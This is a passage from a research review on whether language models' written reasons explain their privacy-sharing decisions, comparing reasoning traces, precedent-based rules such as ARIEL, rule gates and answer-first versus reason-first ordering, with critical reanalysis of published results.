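The sentence about housemates is also a claim that the user sees housemates much as they see friends and parents. A trace can therefore be wrong about the user even when it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Gemini might really have shared the contacts because it treated the groups as similar, while the user saw them as quite different.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which researchers often conflate when they use language models to account for human choices. Accuracy on new cases is enough to show that a model can predict decisions, and readers can judge whether its rationales are plausible. But neither accuracy nor plausibility can establish that the model has explained a decision, which requires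 identifying what actually led the person to it.

When the prompt included a user's past answers, Gemini was accurate enough to count as predicting that user's decisions. Its reasons are also plausible, since many people treat their housemates as friends. To show that those reasons explain the user's choices, researchers would need to test them separately, for example by asking the user about several requests that differ only in whether the recipient is a friend or a housemate.

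Wang's standard is that the evidence must rule out a simpler system that could pass the same test. For example, one model could predict choices from correlations, and a second could then write a convincing reason for each prediction. This system's predictions could be just as accurate and its reasons just as plausible, even though it has no information about why the user chose as they did. Checking that the traces are sensible would not detect such a system.

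### What people do with the reasons

Written reasons could still be worth a loss in accuracy if they helped people catch wrong decisions, regardless of what produced those decisions. Three experiments published in 2026 give little support for this, although the results of one are more favourable to reasoning traces than its abstract suggests.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some mathematics and science but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the reasoning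 trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
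| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The table does not support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their judgments were as accurate as those of the group that saw both sides. The abstract makes the same claim about one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. That includes the lower acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw both sides.

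Participants said the AI's actual trace helped them understand how it reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. The figure was 83% for an argument that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards to support an answer it was given. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, giving 559 people ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. An AI assistant helped them, but it answered only five of the ten correctly. People who saw only its answers solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning did about the same (6.11) but trusted the assistant more (3.83 against 3.61 on a five-point scale). People in all the groups thought they had solved about eight.

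People who saw full traces solved only 5.46, but this doesn't show that full traces harm performance. That group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored the same, which removes the difference in the models' accuracy but not the other differences. Their comparison of summaries with bare answers used GPT-5 throughout, so it is much less confounded.

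*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone, or with a prose explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people's decisions measurably more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

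By contrast, a small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), found that a model's explanations improved people's accuracy by about 29% and raised their confidence by about 25%. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without the explanations. If an explanation revealed the model's conclusion, some of the gain may have come from volunteers copying it.

Most of these participants had little way of checking the AI's answer themselves. A user reviewing a privacy decision can check it more easily, because they know whether they would trust their housemates with their contacts. A written premise gives them something more specific to reject than the bare decision to share. But if the premise played no part in the decision, correcting it may not stop the assistant from repeating the mistake.

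## Deriving the decision from the user's past choices by rule

In ARIEL, by Flemings and colleagues, a short program makes the decision instead of the language model. The model only ranks recipients, kinds of data and conditions of sharing, guided by the user's past answers. The program then compares each new request with those answers and calculates the decision from the rankings. Moving housemates down the ranking would therefore change later decisions predictably.

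### Building the levels

Before any new request arrives, a model reads the user's past judgments and writes a ranked list of levels for each parameter of contextual integrity. Flemings and colleagues call these lists ontologies. The data subject needs no list because it is always the user. In the smart-home data, the sender needs no list either because it is always the company behind the assistant.

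| Parameter | Level 1 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Least sensitive | Most sensitive |
| Sender | Most authority to send the data | Least authority |
| Recipient | Most trusted | Least trusted |
| Transmission principle | Relevant purpose and strong safeguards | No purpose or no safeguards |

For one person in the smart-home survey, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted data types into six levels. It put publicly available information at level 1, contacts at level 4 and health data at level 6.

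The user's own answers take priority. If the user let parents have some data but refused the same request for friends, the model should rank parents as more trusted. A history of 60 answers is bound to leave many gaps, and there the model relies on what people generally think.

### Two rules and a vote

When a request arrives, the program selects the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. For each of these, a model looks up the two differing values in the relevant list and returns their levels. L(new) is the level of the value in the new request, and L(past) is the level of the value in the past request.

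- A past approval gives one vote to share if L(new) ≤ L(past).
- A past refusal gives one vote to withhold if L(past) ≤ L(new).

In the bank example, the user approved sending the full social security number. That approval also counts as a vote for sharing just part of it, which is less sensitive. Approving only part of the number would not count as a vote for sending all of it.

ARIEL shares the data if there are more votes to share than to withhold, and withholds it if there are fewer. If the votes are tied or there are none, it passes the request to the user.

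Courts reason from precedent in a similar way. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a formal account, the result model. Under this model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if every difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for that outcome. ARIEL is more restrictive because it uses only precedents that differ from the new case in a single way.

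### One request and three past judgments

When Gemini wrote out its reasons, it gave the wrong answer to the request to share the user's contacts with housemates for looking up contact details. In this invented version of that request, the model has put parents at level 1 for recipients, and close friends and housemates at level 2. For the transmission principle, it has put looking up contact details at level 1 if the recipient must delete the data afterwards and at level 2 if there is no such condition. The user has already answered three similar requests.

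The user could see a trace like this:

| Past request | Your answer | What differs | Past level | New level | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts to parents, for looking up contact details | Approved | Recipient | 1 | 2 | None |
| Contacts to close friends, for looking up contact details | Approved | Recipient | 2 | 2 | Share |
| Contacts to housemates, for looking up contact details, deleted afterwards | Refused | Transmission principle | 1 | 2 | Withhold |

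The approval for parents doesn't count as a vote because housemates are less trusted than parents. The approval for close friends counts as a vote to allow sharing because housemates are trusted as much as close friends. The refusal counts as a vote against because, under the rule, a user who wouldn't let housemates have the contacts even with a promise of deletion would also refuse without one. The vote is tied at one each, so ARIEL asks the user.

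If the model had ranked housemates a level below close friends, which is probably the better ranking given the refusal, the only vote left would be to withhold, and the result would change. Under the original ranking, if the user had also approved sharing the contacts with siblings and the model had put siblings at level 2, the vote would be two to one for sharing. ARIEL would then give housemates the contacts even though the user had refused them the same data under stricter conditions, because the vote gives every precedent equal weight, however relevant it is to the request.

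The restriction to one difference also discards evidence. In the invented example, the user's refusal to let housemates see their voice command history could influence a direct decision, but it would not count here.

Flemings and colleagues suggest an interface for such traces that would show users the precedents and levels and let them intervene. They have not built it, and they leave testing it with users to future work.

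### What the headline result compares

The next table compares ARIEL with in-context learning (ICL) in which the model could answer "undetermined". In each pair of F1 scores, the first is for sharing and the second is for withholding.

| Data and model | ICL: F1 | ICL: coverage | ARIEL: F1 | ARIEL: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 / 92.2 | 92% | 87.2 / 94.2 | 76% |
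| Smart home, GPT-5 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 98% | 87.4 / 94.2 | 76% |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.3 / 91.7 | 98% | 86.6 / 93.8 | 76% |
| Smart home, Gemma 3 4B | 62.5 / 84.2 | 100% | 75.5 / 88.4 | 74% |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 / 87.2 | 77% | 84.1 / 88.2 | 56% |
| Education, GPT-5 | 74.4 / 83.2 | 98% | 84.8 / 89.2 | 53% |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 / 82.8 | 98% | 84.0 / 88.4 | 53% |
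| Education, Gemma 3 4B | 63.4 / 78.8 | 100% | 80.4 / 86.1 | 54% |

ARIEL has the higher F1 in every row, but it also decides far fewer requests. The 40.6% reduction in error highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from GPT-5 on the education data. F1 for sharing rose from 74.4 to 84.8, so its distance from a perfect score shrank from 25.6 points to 15.2. But the first score covers 2,961 requests and the second only 1,603, because ARIEL passed nearly half of the requests, mostly the harder ones, to the user.

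Flemings and colleagues also report how plain ICL, which has to decide every request, did on just the requests that ARIEL decided. Comparing those scores with ARIEL's removes the difference in coverage. They also make it possible to count mistakes. If *A* and *B* are the two F1 scores written as fractions and *N* is the number of decisions, then

mistakes = *N* / (1 + *A* / (2(1 − *A*)) + *B* / (2(1 − *B*))).

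The counts below are estimates, because the published scores are rounded.

| Data and model | Requests | Plain ICL: F1 | ARIEL: F1 | Plain ICL: mistakes | ARIEL: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,797 | 87.0 / 94.2 | 87.2 / 94.2 | 305 | 303 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 3,810 | 85.7 / 94.0 | 87.4 / 94.2 | 322 | 303 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,824 | 86.5 / 94.0 | 86.6 / 93.8 | 318 | 324 |
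| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,681 | 78.7 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 88.2 | 283 | 228 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 1,603 | 82.0 / 88.6 | 84.8 / 89.2 | 224 | 202 |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,608 | 81.8 / 87.9 | 84.0 / 88.4 | 234 | 216 |

The rules are about as accurate as the models alone on the smart-home requests and somewhat more accurate on the education requests. Gemini made about 55 fewer mistakes with ARIEL, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences for GPT-5 and Claude could be due to chance, depending on how many mistakes the two methods had in common, which the paper doesn't report.

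In this comparison, GPT-5's error in F1 for sharing on the education data falls from 18.0 points to 15.2, a reduction of about 16% rather than the headline 40.6%. Of the 10.4-point reduction in the headline result, roughly 7.6 points come from leaving out hard requests and 2.8 from better decisions on the rest.

Gemma had the largest gains in the first table, but the like-for-like results don't include it. The larger models' F1 for sharing rose by five to nine points when they were scored only on the requests that ARIEL decided. If Gemma's F1 rose by a similar amount, ARIEL's more accurate decisions would still account for about five points of its gain on the smart-home data and ten on the education data. A small model may benefit more than a larger one from having a program make the final comparison.

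### Is it useful to pass on the hard requests?

ARIEL is good at finding the requests that a model is likely to get wrong. On the smart-home data, Gemini made roughly 600 mistakes with plain ICL, and nearly half of them were on the 1,203 requests that ARIEL left undecided. When Gemini had the option to leave requests undecided, it did so for only 387.

But the user has to answer the 1,203 requests that ARIEL passes on. Gemini would have decided about three quarters of them correctly, so the user would answer about four questions for every mistake avoided. Flemings and colleagues wanted an assistant that interrupts people less, because constant questions tire them and make them careless. Whether four questions per mistake is too many depends on how much harm the mistake would do.

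A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could let the model decide the requests that ARIEL leaves undecided. With Gemini on the smart-home data, this combination would make about 598 mistakes, compared with 600 for plain ICL. On the education data, it would make about 654 instead of 708. Nobody has run this combination, but the numbers follow from the published scores because the two methods would handle separate requests. Between half and three quarters of the decisions could be traced to precedents, with no loss of accuracy compared with letting the model decide every request.

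There may be ways to find the hard requests with less computation. Groschupp and colleagues, who had models decide on smartphone permissions, measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its answer, so that doubtful requests could go to the user. Flemings and colleagues did not test this method. Having plain ICL abstain from its 1,203 least confident smart-home decisions would show whether ARIEL finds mistakes better than the model's own probabilities do.

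ARIEL also needs a long history. When Flemings and colleagues cut the number of past judgments from 60 to 20, F1 for sharing fell by 3.4 points with ARIEL and by 8.8 with ICL that allowed "undetermined". They take this as a sign that ARIEL works better with little data. But ARIEL also decided substantially fewer requests, because fewer had a precedent that differed in only one parameter. Its F1 fell less partly because it decided only the requests with such a close precedent.

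### Where the model still makes judgments

Anyone with the levels and the past answers can redo the comparison in ARIEL's last step and get the same result, and changing a level has a known effect on the decision. Written reasoning has no such guaranteed link to the decision, as the experiments on deleting and altering it showed.

The levels themselves come from a language model, and the trace doesn't explain them. A user can see that housemates are level with close friends but not why. The researchers' sample of 20 ARIEL errors, with Gemini on the smart-home data, shows how much depends on this step:

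| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| The model ranked the levels wrongly | 10 |
| The model put a value at the wrong level | 5 |
| The user's past answers contradicted the new one | 5 |

So 15 of the 20 errors arose in the two steps that a model carries out. Many of the ranking errors resemble Gemini's written claim about housemates, except that the guess is now a level in a list.

The mistake is easier to find and fix in ARIEL because it is one entry in a list. Correcting the entry would also correct every other decision that depends on it, but until someone does, it can affect many decisions.

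The instructions to the model also hide some of its uncertainty. The prompt for finding a value's level requires the model to choose the best fit when a value is ambiguous, and includes the instruction "Do not refuse to map." ARIEL passes a request to the user when precedents are missing or tied, but it cannot do so when the model was unsure of a level. Allowing the model to answer "unclear" at this step would let the user settle such cases. This would probably help with the transmission principle, which caused many of the wrong placements because it combines a purpose with a condition.

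### When a single ranking is not enough

The two rules assume that one ranking of data types holds in every situation, but Flemings and colleagues give a counterexample. A user may be more reluctant to share their income than their social security number with their parents, and feel the opposite way about friends. Any single ranking will then be wrong for one of the two groups. If it places the social security number as more sensitive, a refusal to tell parents about income counts as a vote to withhold the number from them too, even though the user might not mind sharing it.

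Ranking recipients by trust has the same problem. Suppose a user lets a pharmacy's app see their prescriptions to arrange refills. If parents rank as more trusted than the app, the approval counts as a vote for showing the prescriptions to the user's parents for the same purpose, which many adults would not want. Contextual integrity predicts this problem, because it holds that a recipient's suitability depends on the particular data and purpose, which a single scale of trust leaves out.

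Flemings and colleagues reply that ARIEL is accurate even without rankings that vary by context. Its results in these two surveys support this for the requests it decides, but each survey covers only one setting. An assistant that deals with someone's bank, doctor, employer and family would face more cases like the pharmacy one.

### Contradictions, changes of mind and new users

People also contradict themselves. In one of the researchers' examples, a user refuses to share banking information with a third party that must keep it confidential, but approves sharing it without any safeguard. When ARIEL gets such a request wrong, an outside observer can't easily tell whether the cause is the user's inconsistency or a mistake in the levels.

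The vote settles a contradiction by counting, which can hide it from the user. Flemings and colleagues mention a stricter version that would reveal contradictions by asking the user whenever precedents conflict, but they don't say how much this would lower coverage.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* offers another solution, from legal reasoning. It resolves conflicts between precedents by when the courts decided them and how senior the courts were. A privacy assistant has no hierarchy of courts, but it could give priority to the user's latest answer. This would also help when preferences change, which ARIEL cannot detect. Flemings and colleagues could not have tested such a rule on their questionnaire data.

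ARIEL has to abstain on every request for a new user, because it has no past answers to count as votes. It could use general norms instead, but these predicted individual choices poorly in the same experiments. The researchers suggest finding a small set of questions that reveals the most about a new user's preferences.

Groschupp and colleagues instead have users write a short privacy statement during setup. It can contain general attitudes, rules of thumb or specific rules, such as sharing location only for navigation. The model then decides each request itself, using the statement. This works from the first day, but the decisions again cannot be traced. Flemings and colleagues also doubt that people can state their preferences fully in advance. A specific rule in such a statement could serve as ARIEL's first precedent, though neither group tried this.

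### Other systems that separate facts from decisions

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) also moves the decision from the model to a set of rules. In this system, a gate decides which documents an assistant may retrieve for a member of staff. Every document has a label giving its sensitivity level and the roles that may see it. For example, to open a patient's record, a nurse must have a permitted role and be assigned to that patient. The gate does not use the wording of the request, so rephrasing the request cannot get more documents released.

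The researchers tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. Using hand-written labels, the gate followed their policy in every decision. This confirms that the program works but is little evidence of its accuracy, because the labels themselves defined the policy.

The researchers then had models write the labels and changed nothing else. In the table, "sensitivity" and "roles" give the percentage of documents on which the model matched the researchers' label exactly. The last column counts the requests whose outcome varied when a model labeled the same documents five times.

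| Model | Sensitivity | Roles | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Outcome varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78 | 55 | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking off | 83 | 57 | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 | 52 | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 30 | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 23 | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 80 | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82 | 69 | 16 | 36 | 13 |

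The policy allowed only 259 of the 2,520 requests, and GPT-5.4's labels led the gate to refuse 100 of those 259, or nearly 40%. Thinking made little difference to Opus 4.8. A majority vote over the five sets of labels didn't solve the problem either. For Sonnet 5, it produced 66 wrong releases, more than any single set did.

Thornton and colleagues restored one field of the label at a time and traced every wrong release to the list of roles. They argue that a model can describe what a document contains, but that someone with authority has to decide who should see it, because the document doesn't settle that. ARIEL's errors show a similar pattern. Ranking the levels, which requires knowing whom the user trusts, produced twice as many errors as placing a value in an existing list, but the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

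The mismatches were judged against one annotator's labels, so some may be reasonable disagreements about who needs a document. The variation between runs doesn't depend on those labels, and ARIEL could vary too. Its model looks up levels afresh for each request, so it may not always put the same value at the same level. Flemings and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Storing each value's level after the first lookup would at least keep ARIEL consistent.

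Thornton and colleagues did not have models decide the 2,520 requests directly, so their experiment can't show whether rules applied to a model's labels are more accurate than the model alone. They did test models alone on 214 cases from court rulings under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the rulings in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. They left the gate out of this test because its answers would only have reflected the policy they wrote for it.

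The compiler in *NOMOS* (2026) instead uses a model once, to extract rules from an organisation's written policy. The system then checks each action an assistant proposes against these rules, without using a model. The checks use only facts from the user's messages and the results of earlier actions, so an assistant cannot get an action approved by claiming, for example, that the customer has already confirmed it.

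*ToolGuardian* (2026) comes closest to comparing rules with a model on the same facts. It describes software tools by a standard set of facts and applies rules written in a logic programming language to decide whether an assistant may use them. The researchers also gave these facts to an open reasoning model, along with explicit guidance on the policy and a fixed output format. They call the model's results encouraging and attribute much of its success to the structured input.

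This fits ARIEL's results on the smart-home data, where every request was already divided into the same few fields and plain ICL did about as well as the rules. Organising the facts may matter more for accuracy than whether a rule or a model makes the final decision. People can still check rules and get the same answer from them each time, but *ToolGuardian* cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It recommends testing the rules on independently written scenarios, and deliberately introducing errors to see whether the tests catch them.

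## Deciding first and explaining afterwards

ARIEL's decisions are traceable because a program makes them, but the program needs every request to arrive in the same few fields. When requests are less uniform, a developer can keep the model's direct decision and ask for the reasons afterwards. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the explanation may only be an argument for a decision that the model reached in some other way.

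### Asking in two steps

The safest version uses two separate requests. The first contains only the case *x*, and the model draws its decision *d* from p(d | x). The second contains the case and the decision, and the model draws its reasons *r* from p(r | x, d).

If a developer requests the decision first and the explanation in a second request, the first request is identical to asking for a decision alone, so accuracy can't change. Asking for reasons in the same prompt could still affect the decision. With two requests, the developer can also wait to request the explanation until someone questions the decision.

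The weakness is that the second request includes the decision, so the model will tend to write text that supports it. If the first request had returned "withhold", the same model could probably have written an equally fluent argument for withholding. The explanation may still be accurate, since the same model is reading the same case and may pick out what drove its decision, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

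Sometimes the mismatch is visible. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* gives an example in which a small model correctly answered that some orange vehicles at an airport were for air traffic, then explained that they were shuttles for passengers. A reader who judged the answer by its explanation would have wrongly rejected it.

### An early comparison

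Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, compared the two orders well before today's language models. They paid people to explain the labels in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label shows whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled a contradiction, with the explanation that holding a stick means using one's hands.

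The researchers then trained small neural networks to produce labels and explanations. Some versions had an attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to particular earlier words as it generates text. They graded 100 explanations from each version by hand.

| Network | Correct labels (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0 | none |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0 | 34.7 |
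| Explanation, then label | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7 | 64.3 |

Models lost a little over two points of accuracy when they explained first and none when they explained afterwards. Label accuracy varied by less than half a point between training runs, so the loss is real.

Explaining first produced more correct explanations, but the order is only one possible reason. The researchers selected the label-first network for its labels and the explanation-first networks for their explanations. One explanation-first network also had attention, an advantage the label-first network lacked, so the fairer comparison is between the label-first network (34.7% correct explanations) and the explanation-first network without attention (49.8%).

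Their explain-first system was also stricter than a modern prompt. One network wrote the explanation, and another chose the label from the explanation alone, without seeing the two sentences. In the notation used here, it drew the label from p(d | r) rather than p(d | x, r). When the second network read explanations written by people, it got 96.8% of the labels right, so most of the errors came from bad explanations. A language model that explains first still has the whole case in its prompt, so its reader can't assume that the label depended only on the explanation.

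### Recent comparisons of order

Neither order is consistently more accurate for modern models. The next table gives accuracy on fact-checking from *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) and on three tests of video understanding from *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*. None of these models were trained in either order for the test.

| Task | Model | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
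| Fact-checking | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Video: specialist subjects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Video: specialist subjects | Video-R1 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Video: spatial questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| Video: spatial questions | Video-R1 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Video: general questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| Video: general questions | Video-R1 | 51.0 | 55.1 |

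Models did better when they answered first in all six video comparisons, even Video-R1, a model trained to reason. Output format could explain part of the gap. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* asked two models for an answer and a rationale as fields of a JSON record. When the rationale came first, Qwen-VL more often wrapped the record in extra markup or wrote "None of the options provided", and simple scoring programs could not extract an answer from these responses.

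The same paper shows that giving the rationale before the answer can change which option a model favours, with little effect on its overall accuracy. Qwen-VL had to match a caption to one of two pictures. With the answer first, it was right 42.5% of the time when the first picture was correct and 82.5% when the second was. With the rationale first, the figures were 71.5% and 55.5%. The averages were almost the same, at 62.5% and 63.5%.

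The researchers trained both models on 100,000 examples of judging whether a picture supports a sentence. Each model learned both orders with the same rationales. After training, the results were more regular and most of the formatting errors were gone. The table gives F1 for each label.

| Correct label | Qwen-VL: reasons first | Qwen-VL: answer first | LLaVA: reasons first | LLaVA: answer first |
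|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 83.4 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Neither | 71.0 | 73.5 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Contradicted | 87.4 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 86.4 |

Answering first scored one to five points higher than explaining first on every label. With more than 14,000 test cases, a gap that consistent is unlikely to be chance. The test had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether answering first did as well as answering with no explanation.

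The paper also treats agreement between the two orders as a sign that the explanations are faithful. This is doubtful, because the answers would also agree if the explanations had no influence. On one picture-matching task, LLaVA's answers agreed 98.7% of the time but were right 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first picture.

When reasoning improves a model's accuracy, answering first loses that improvement. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes one case, in which answering first weakened a step-by-step prompt. Mathematics is the obvious area of risk.

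Diffusion language models start from a blank passage and fill in words anywhere in it over many steps, so a reader can't tell from the layout whether the reasons came before the decision. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* found that one such model, LLaDA, settled its fact-checking verdict within the first few steps, even when the justification came before it in the text. When the researchers forced the model to fill in 90% of its reasoning first, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. On mathematics, however, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that delaying the answer improved accuracy in all three models it tested.

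### Testing an explanation on altered cases

An explanation written after the decision can't have caused it, so deleting or rewriting the explanation would reveal nothing about how the model decides. But a developer can still test whether the explanation is accurate by altering the case and running the model again.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test formally. A predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees a case, the model's decision and an altered case, and predicts the decision on the altered case. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. The value of the explanation is

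gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it.

The predictor has to forecast the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes a warning that the model makes mistakes, so the predictor can't assume it will answer correctly.

In this example with invented numbers, a bank asks for part of the user's social security number. The assistant shares it in 29 of 30 runs and explains afterwards that the user had already approved sending this bank the full number. A developer writes four altered requests and runs each 30 times.

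| Altered request | Predicted from the decision alone | Predicted with the explanation | Times shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier approval is missing | Share | Withhold | 28 |
| An advertising agency asks | Withhold | Withhold | 3 |
| An unknown firm with "Bank" in its name asks | Withhold | Withhold | 27 |
| The bank asks for the full number again | Share | Share | 29 |

Predicting from the decision alone gets three of the four results right, and predicting from the explanation gets two, so the explanation's gain is −25 percentage points. The assistant shares without the approval and shares with a stranger that calls itself a bank. The explanation "I share when a bank asks" would have predicted all four results, for a gain of 25 points, so it describes the assistant's behavior more accurately even though it is a worse reason for sharing.

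The two explanations lead to the same predictions for the advertising agency and the repeated request, and a test made up only of such cases would give both a gain of zero or close to it. An alteration is useful when a plausible rival explanation leads to a different prediction.

### How well explanations predict

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare reasons written before an answer with reasons written after it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Two judge models then predicted the three models' answers to altered questions.

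| Judge | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The explanations written afterwards were at least as useful as those written beforehand. People also predicted the model's answers better when they had explanations. This is good evidence that a developer who only wants to predict what a model will do need not accept a loss of accuracy by having it write its reasons first.

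The size of the gains is less certain. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on its version of an easy set where guessing would give about 50%, so judges could apparently decline to predict, and this counted as a failure. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations making judges more willing to guess. An explanation of a factual answer also shows what the model believes about laptops and Aristotle, which helps judges predict its answers to related questions whether or not those beliefs produced the first answer.

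The benefit also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but left much room for improvement when it gave medical suggestions. They suggest that testing explanations by how well people can predict the model's output suits tasks of skill better than tasks of knowledge. Privacy decisions need both skill and knowledge.

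A developer can also investigate a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model looks for odd behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the second model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

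An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that. This is far too much to spend on every request to share a few digits, but reasonable for a type of decision that an assistant will make thousands of times.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by 15 points or less. They trust these measurements more than the investigator's written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete. Readers may conclude that a tested explanation predicts the model's decisions on cases like those tested, but not that the model computes its decisions the way the explanation describes.

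### Reasons in training only

Reasons can also improve a model's decisions without coming before them. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* trained driving models on 175,000 examples from underground car parks, using data from the carmaker Li Auto. Given an image and a task such as finding the exit, the model outputs a command such as "turn right". Another task was to plot a path towards a target on an open road.

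The training examples contained the same commands and reasons in a different order. With reasons first, training raises

log p(r | x) + log p(d | x, r),

so the model learns to decide with correct reasons in front of it. With the decision first, training raises

log p(d | x) + log p(r | x, d),

so it learns to decide from the image and also to explain. Both terms adjust the same weights, which is how learning to explain might improve the decision. When the car has to act, the system can stop after the command and never generate the explanation.

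| Training and use | Navigation F1 | Average path error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 73.49 | 1.82 |
| Reasons, then decision | 72.14 | 1.83 |
| Decision, then reasons | 74.50 | 1.80 |
| Improved reasons, then decision | 73.85 | 1.74 |

In navigation, deciding first scored 2.4 points higher than reasoning first and one point higher than training without reasons. The advantage over reasoning first is fairly convincing, because a model trained on a mixture of both orders also scored higher when it decided first (74.04) than when it reasoned first (71.71), using the same weights. The one-point gain over training without reasons is less certain, since the test had only about 5,000 cases.

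The last row weakens the case for always deciding first. The researchers improved the reasons by cutting irrelevant details and safety reminders and linking each observation to the action. The improved reasons were about 40% shorter. When they came before the decision, the navigation score was nearly as high as when the model decided first, and the path error was the lowest of all. Bad explanations therefore caused some of the accuracy loss from explaining first. The effect also depended on the model's ability, since reasoning first raised navigation F1 from 63.73 to 68.89 in a model with no earlier training on driving.

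The researchers tested whether the reasons controlled the decision by changing the reasoning trace and leaving the image alone. When every trace concluded that the car should turn right, F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept each model-written trace but reversed its directions, so that "turn left" became "turn right", F1 was 16.80. The reversed traces also ended with a reversed decision, so copying the last line would produce the same collapse. The second result therefore doesn't prove, as the researchers claim, that the model follows the reasoning and doesn't just copy words. On the path task, where the trace doesn't contain the coordinates, the same two changes raised the average error only from 1.83 metres to 2.00 and 1.88 respectively.

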